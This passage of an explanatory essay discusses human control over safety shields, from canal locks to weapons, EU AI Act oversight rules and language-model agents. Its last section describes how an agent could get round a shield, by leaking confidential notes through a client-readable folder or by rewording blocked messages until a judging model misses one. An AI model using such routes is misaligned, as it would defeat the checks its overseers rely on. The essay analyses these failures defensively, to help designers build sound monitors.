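Könighofer and colleagues' software can explain why a waypoint is missing from the operator's list, but people might not accept the explanation. The closest evidence comes from robots that show what they intend to do. In interviews for *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (2026), ten participants preferred assistance that conveyed the robot's intent, one preferred assistance that didn't, and one preferred no assistance. That experiment tested guidance, and people may react differently to a refusal. The arrows in the racing simulator don't show whether explanations help either, because drivers saw them with both filters.

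*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports experimental findings that explanations can also increase over-reliance on software, but that they reduce it when checking the software's answer is easy compared with solving the task alone. This favours explaining a blocked waypoint with a single sequence of events that leads to a violation, rather than with a graph of possible continuations that an operator can't check in time.

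*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on a recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. With a correcting shield, the operator proposes a move before the software responds, while a preemptive shield shows its list first. Operators of a correcting shield might therefore stay more alert, but they would also have to cope with software that sometimes makes a different move from the one they proposed. An experiment could give operators the same mission with each shield, both with and without reasons for its output, and add a fault to the specification to see who notices.

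## What legal and ethical demands for human control ask of such designs

An operator who notices a fault in the specification can help only if the system lets them act on it. Many laws and ethical codes require some power of this kind, under names such as human control, human oversight and human judgment.

### In the loop, on the loop and in control

A person is in the loop if the machine can't act until they do, and on the loop if they can intervene but don't have to. A lock keeper is in the loop if the gates move only when the keeper pushes a button. In the car that Li and colleagues describe, the driver is on the loop until the software hands over control.

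Neither term shows whether the person makes any difference. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to an international group of experts on autonomous weapons. The delegation argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little judgment, if they were "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes. It added that automation can itself implement human judgment. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the system's performance.

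Meaningful human control is a stricter idea. According to Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the term in a 2013 report on British weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later drew on a theory of moral responsibility to set two conditions for it. The mechanism behind an action must respond to reasons for and against that action, and someone must own the mechanism and be able to answer for the result. At a lock, this would mean that the keeper's good reason for admitting a second barge can change what the gates do, and that investigators can find a responsible person after an accident. Liu and Xu note that the term still has no agreed definition and no place in international humanitarian law.

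Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that a person with only a nominal role can serve as cover for an automated decision. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that makes a system look safe by mentioning a person in the loop. They cite Ben Green's argument that oversight policies allow public agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and avoid accountability for the harm. An EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have strengthened companies' incentive to describe their systems as having a human in the loop, because it left out systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the person has on decisions, and what evidence there is for it.

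With a synthesised controller, software can answer part of that question by counting the permitted moves in each situation, which shows whether the operator has a choice. The toy lock has four situations in its winning region, and only "both closed" leaves the keeper more than one move. If the keeper also had to press a button in the other three, they would be approving the only possible move, though at a real lock they would still choose when to press it. The count doesn't show whether the operator thinks about the choice.

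### Three sets of rules

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring and in decisions about public benefits. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text on human oversight as of July 2026. The people responsible for oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
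- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

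Article 14 may never apply directly to a controller for lock gates. The same amendment moved machinery to a separate regime, and the European Commission must now write matching requirements into machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. It is also uncertain whether a table of moves computed in advance counts as AI. It could count even without machine learning, because the amendment's list of AI types includes systems based on symbolic AI, search and optimisation. A shield that prevents collisions would at least fit the new definition of a safety component, which is any component intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety.

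The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, instead gives rights to the person affected by a decision. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, describes the present rule as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as explicit consent or necessity for a contract. The Commission has proposed relaxing this rule. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, a draft compromise between the member states in March 2026 appeared to drop that change.

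Wilson and colleagues worry that, because of the word "solely", the article may no longer protect an applicant once a person plays even a small part in the decision. The UK's data protection regulator insists that human input be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues find that papers, suppliers and deployed systems rarely make clear how to achieve this.

The main US text on human control of weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete an attack within the time, area and other limits that they intended, or else break off the attack or ask the operator for further input. The controls must show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Most autonomous weapons also need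 approval from senior officials before development and again before use, and a substantial change to the algorithms, mission or surroundings requires a new review.

An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon. It also objects to describing human control in terms of "loops", because the word suggests continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons lack. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered that the directive be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, so the 2023 wording may since have changed. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the phrase about human judgment into law. But the bill doesn't explain what that judgment would look like, according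 to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Requirements also vary between fields. Firlej and Taeihagh contrast the weapons directive with guidance from the US Department of Transportation that no longer treats human control as necessary for self-driving vehicles. Some states nevertheless required safety drivers.

### Five designs against these demands

A menu of permitted moves meets most of the demands in ordinary operation. Nothing happens until the operator chooses, and the operator can ignore any recommendation. The model and its assumptions also tell the operator precisely what the system's limits are, which is hard to establish for a learned program. Reversing a choice is more difficult, because a safety guarantee doesn't ensure that the operator can return to an earlier state. The designer can add that requirement, much as a nonblocking supervisor always keeps a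 path to a marked state. The operator still can't override the system to make a move it has disabled.

A correcting shield leaves the same choices open but can replace the operator's command with a different one. Assigning responsibility then depends on records. If the software stores the command, the replacement and the rule that made the command unsafe, investigators can tell whether the operator or the shield caused a movement. This is harder when software blends commands at random, as in the wheelchair experiments. If the software gave the user's commands a weight of zero, a user with a joystick would appear to be in control but have no effect, which is a form of humanwashing.

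A request leaves the person in full control of their own moves but doesn't give them control of the machine. The cook who keeps refusing the three-onion soup still can't make the robot give up the recipe. To satisfy Article 14, someone would also need the power to stop the robot or change its goal. The designer should also be careful about responsibility, because a proof that the robot succeeds if the cook cooperates makes every failure look like the cook's fault, even if the cook never agreed to that assumption.

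The handover method of Li and colleagues comes closest to the rule about overriding, because the software never overrules the driver. It also resembles the procedure in the U.S. Department of Defense directive, since it calls on a person when it can no longer guarantee the intended result. But Liu and Xu cite a definition of meaningful control that requires people to make informed choices in adequate time, and a driver who gets control half a second before a crash becomes responsible for it without having time to prevent it.

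Designing Article 14's stop button is a small synthesis problem. The designer must choose situations in which the system can remain safely forever, then compute a strategy that reaches one of them from anywhere in the winning region. The toy lock's fallback, which closes any open gate and then waits, reaches such a situation in at most two moves. Cutting the power immediately is simpler, but it is safe only if the machine can safely stop halfway through a movement. For the Algera complex, synthesis had not established that moving gates would stop.

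People who write a system's specification control it indirectly, because they decide its goals. Liu and Xu regard this as one of the two main human powers, along with the final say over crucial choices. Written requirements also make responsibility easier to trace. Each of the 234 requirements for Lock III could carry its author's name and a reason, and an operator whose command is blocked could look up both. Sometimes several requirements together block a command in a way that none of their authors foresaw, so someone also has to be responsible for the whole specification. Approval before use is a natural point to assign that responsibility, and the US rule on new reviews suggests repeating the approval when the requirements or the model change.

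### Who has the last word

The central conflict arises when a shield overrules the human overseer. A shield that checks only a learned program's commands makes the program safer and still lets a person override it. But if the shield also checks the overseer's commands, it can replace them with its own move, and Article 14 would ordinarily let the overseer override that output.

Liu and Xu argue that the person should have the final say, because a system that prevents human decisions from taking effect, for instance by letting an algorithm overrule human adjustments, undermines the core of meaningful control. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on practical grounds, because no model captures everything that can happen on a road. The lock keeper with a faulty sensor shows how the two arguments support each other. The camera shows that the upstream gate is shut, so the keeper has a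 good reason to open the downstream gate, but the mechanism can't respond to that reason. It would also be unfair to blame the keeper for the delay.

One argument for the shield is that people on the boats need protection from a tired or malicious keeper who might open both gates. A guarantee that the keeper can override doesn't give them that protection. The purpose of Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so an override that floods the lock would defeat it. The shield's defenders can also argue that it enforces one human decision against another, because people wrote its rules, with more time and better advice than a keeper has in an emergency. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" may allow such a limit on the keeper's control, but the text doesn't settle the question.

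Both sides have a point, and the right choice depends partly on whether the operator or the shield is more likely to be wrong. If the model is well tested and operators often make the mistake that the shield prevents, an override will probably cause more accidents than it avoids. If sensors often fail, or the system often enters situations that nobody modelled, the reverse may be true. A designer can estimate this by checking records of blocked commands to see how many would have done harm.

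It also matters whether doing nothing is safe. A shield that blocks a weapon from firing outside an agreed area leaves the decision to attack with a person, and the worst result of an unnecessary block is usually a missed target, though that can be serious if the weapon is defending people. A lock keeper can normally wait. A fast car or aircraft may have only one safe move left, and a shield that forbids all the others is then in effect commanding that one. An operator therefore gives up much less control to a shield on a lock than to the same kind of shield on an aircraft.

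### Hard limits and rules that a person can lift

A designer can treat requirements that protect other people's lives as hard limits and let an operator lift the rest. Tumova and Dimarogonas make a related distinction between hard and soft advice, but they base it on what the guarantee requires rather than on whom a rule protects.

For safety objectives, the deletion algorithm can support this division directly. The software runs it twice, once with all the rules and once with only the hard limits. Let $W_{\text{all}}$ and $W_{\text{hard}}$ be the two winning regions. Since fewer rules can only make the region larger, $W_{\text{all}}$ lies inside $W_{\text{hard}}$, and every move permitted under all the rules is also permitted under the hard limits. As long as the play is in $W_{\text{all}}$, the panel can treat moves as follows:

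| Move | What the panel does | What remains guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted under all the rules | Carries it out immediately | All the rules |
| Permitted only under the hard limits | Asks the operator to confirm and give a reason | The hard limits |
| Not permitted under the hard limits | Disables it | All the rules |

Suppose the upstream gate of the toy lock must stay shut at night to save water. A keeper who wants to let in a rescue boat can lift that rule, but still can't open both gates at the same time.

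Before the keeper confirms, the software can also work out whether the lock can return to following all the rules. It starts with $R_0 = W_{\text{all}}$ and works outwards:

$$R_{i+1} = R_i \cup \big(W_{\text{hard}} \cap \mathrm{Pre}(R_i)\big).$$

From a situation in $R_i$, the controller can get back to $W_{\text{all}}$ in at most i steps without breaking a hard limit. For the rescue boat, two moves are enough after the gate has opened, one to start closing it and one to let it finish. If a situation is in none of these sets, the environment may be able to prevent a return, and the panel should warn the operator.

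This doesn't help the keeper with the faulty sensor, because the rule against opening both gates is the kind that should be hard. But the keeper wants to correct a false reading, not break the rule. The panel could let them report that the upstream gate is shut, then apply the same rule to the corrected situation. The guarantee would depend on the report being true, and the keeper would be responsible for a statement that others can check against the camera recording. A second person could confirm the report before the panel accepts it. Article 14 has a similar safeguard for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

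Someone has to decide which rules are hard. If the manufacturer decides alone, it may enforce a production target as strictly as a rule that protects lives. Liu and Xu would resist hard limits in the most dangerous cases, because they want people to have more authority as the risk increases. A limit that only prevents harm is easier to reconcile with their view than software that chooses whom to harm, but the disagreement remains in cases where blocking a move can itself be fatal.

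### Decisions without a map

All these methods need a model of the possible situations and a written specification. A lock has a few moving parts, sensors that report their positions, and rules that engineers can write down. Decisions about welfare or hiring mostly lack these things.

One reason is that their results are hard to observe. Wilson and colleagues argue that the image of a loop suits a robot, whose sensors report back to the controller, but not most decision systems, where the outcome doesn't routinely return to the sources of the information. Synthesis depends on the same kind of feedback. A sensor shows within seconds whether a gate has closed, but an employer almost never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Software therefore can't enforce a specification such as "never reject the best candidate". A probabilistic version has the same problem, because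 estimating the chance of a wrong rejection also requires knowing which rejections were wrong.

The procedure around a decision is easier to specify. A benefits office could require that a caseworker review an application before anyone refuses it. The map then needs to record only whether each application has been reviewed, and the software can disable "refuse" until it has. The software could also enforce a reply deadline or keep a way to appeal open.

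But the software records a review when the caseworker clicks "reviewed", so the proof would still hold if they opened each file for two seconds and clicked without reading it. Synthesis can thus guarantee that a human is present without guaranteeing that they exercise any judgment, which is what Wilson and colleagues warn about. A minimum reading time would slow the caseworker down but might not make the review more thoughtful.

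A menu of permitted moves can also obscure who makes the decision. Suppose the caseworker can approve an application only if a program gives it a high enough score, and must otherwise refuse it. Because a person presses the button every time, the office might argue that the decision isn't based solely on automated processing. But counting the permitted moves would show that the caseworker has no choice. If the caseworker could always approve or refuse, and the score was only advice, they would have a real choice, although automation bias might keep them from using it.

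The same division between procedure and judgment applies to weapons. Software can check whether an attack stays inside an area or ends on time if its sensors are accurate. It is much harder to specify when the expected harm to civilians is excessive, because that requires weighing things that have no common measure.

### Shields for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions such as reading files, sending emails or paying bills. Its tasks are often open-ended, but it acts through a limited set of software tools. A designer can put a shield between the agent and the tools to check each action before it happens. The shield doesn't need a model of how the agent chooses its actions, just as a lock's shield doesn't need a model of the keeper. If every action passes through the shield and the map is accurate, a safety guarantee holds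 whatever text the language model produces.

An agent that answers clients' questions might have two rules. It may not email anyone outside the company after opening a confidential file, and it must answer every client by email within ten moves. It can't follow both rules if a question is waiting after it has opened a file. Clients may write at any time, so the deletion algorithm treats every situation in which the agent has opened a file as lost, and never lets the agent open one.

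A simpler filter that checks only whether the current action breaks a rule would let the agent open the file, because the conflict comes later. Synthesis finds the conflict in advance, so the designer can change the rules, for example to let the agent restart with an empty memory before it answers or pass the question to a colleague. If handing over the question counts as an answer, the agent can open the file safely, but the client gets a reply only if the colleague writes one.

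The guarantee covers only the emails. If the agent saves confidential notes in a folder that clients can read, they can get the information without the agent breaking either rule. Restarting the agent doesn't help if it reads its old notes afterwards. The designer can add the folder to the map, but has to think of it first. This is harder than listing the gates of a lock, because an agent with general access to a computer has far more routes available.

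A rule such as "never reveal confidential information" would express the aim better, but the software would have to recognise the information in any wording. A second language model could judge each message, and the shield could block those it marks as leaks. The guarantee would then be only as good as that judgment. If the second model independently missed one leak in a hundred, a hundred attempts would get at least one through with a probability of

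$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

An agent that kept rewording a blocked message might succeed sooner, because its attempts wouldn't be independent.

Human approval has a similar weakness. A shield can guarantee that the agent never makes a payment before someone has approved it, as long as the approval is authentic and applies to that exact payment, but not that the person checked the invoice. If the agent sends 300 requests a day, the approver may end up pressing the button reflexively, like the weapons operator in the US delegation's example. The designer could instead set a hard limit on total spending, let the agent make small payments to known suppliers within it, and ask a person only about the rest. The approver would then have fewer decisions to make and more time for each.
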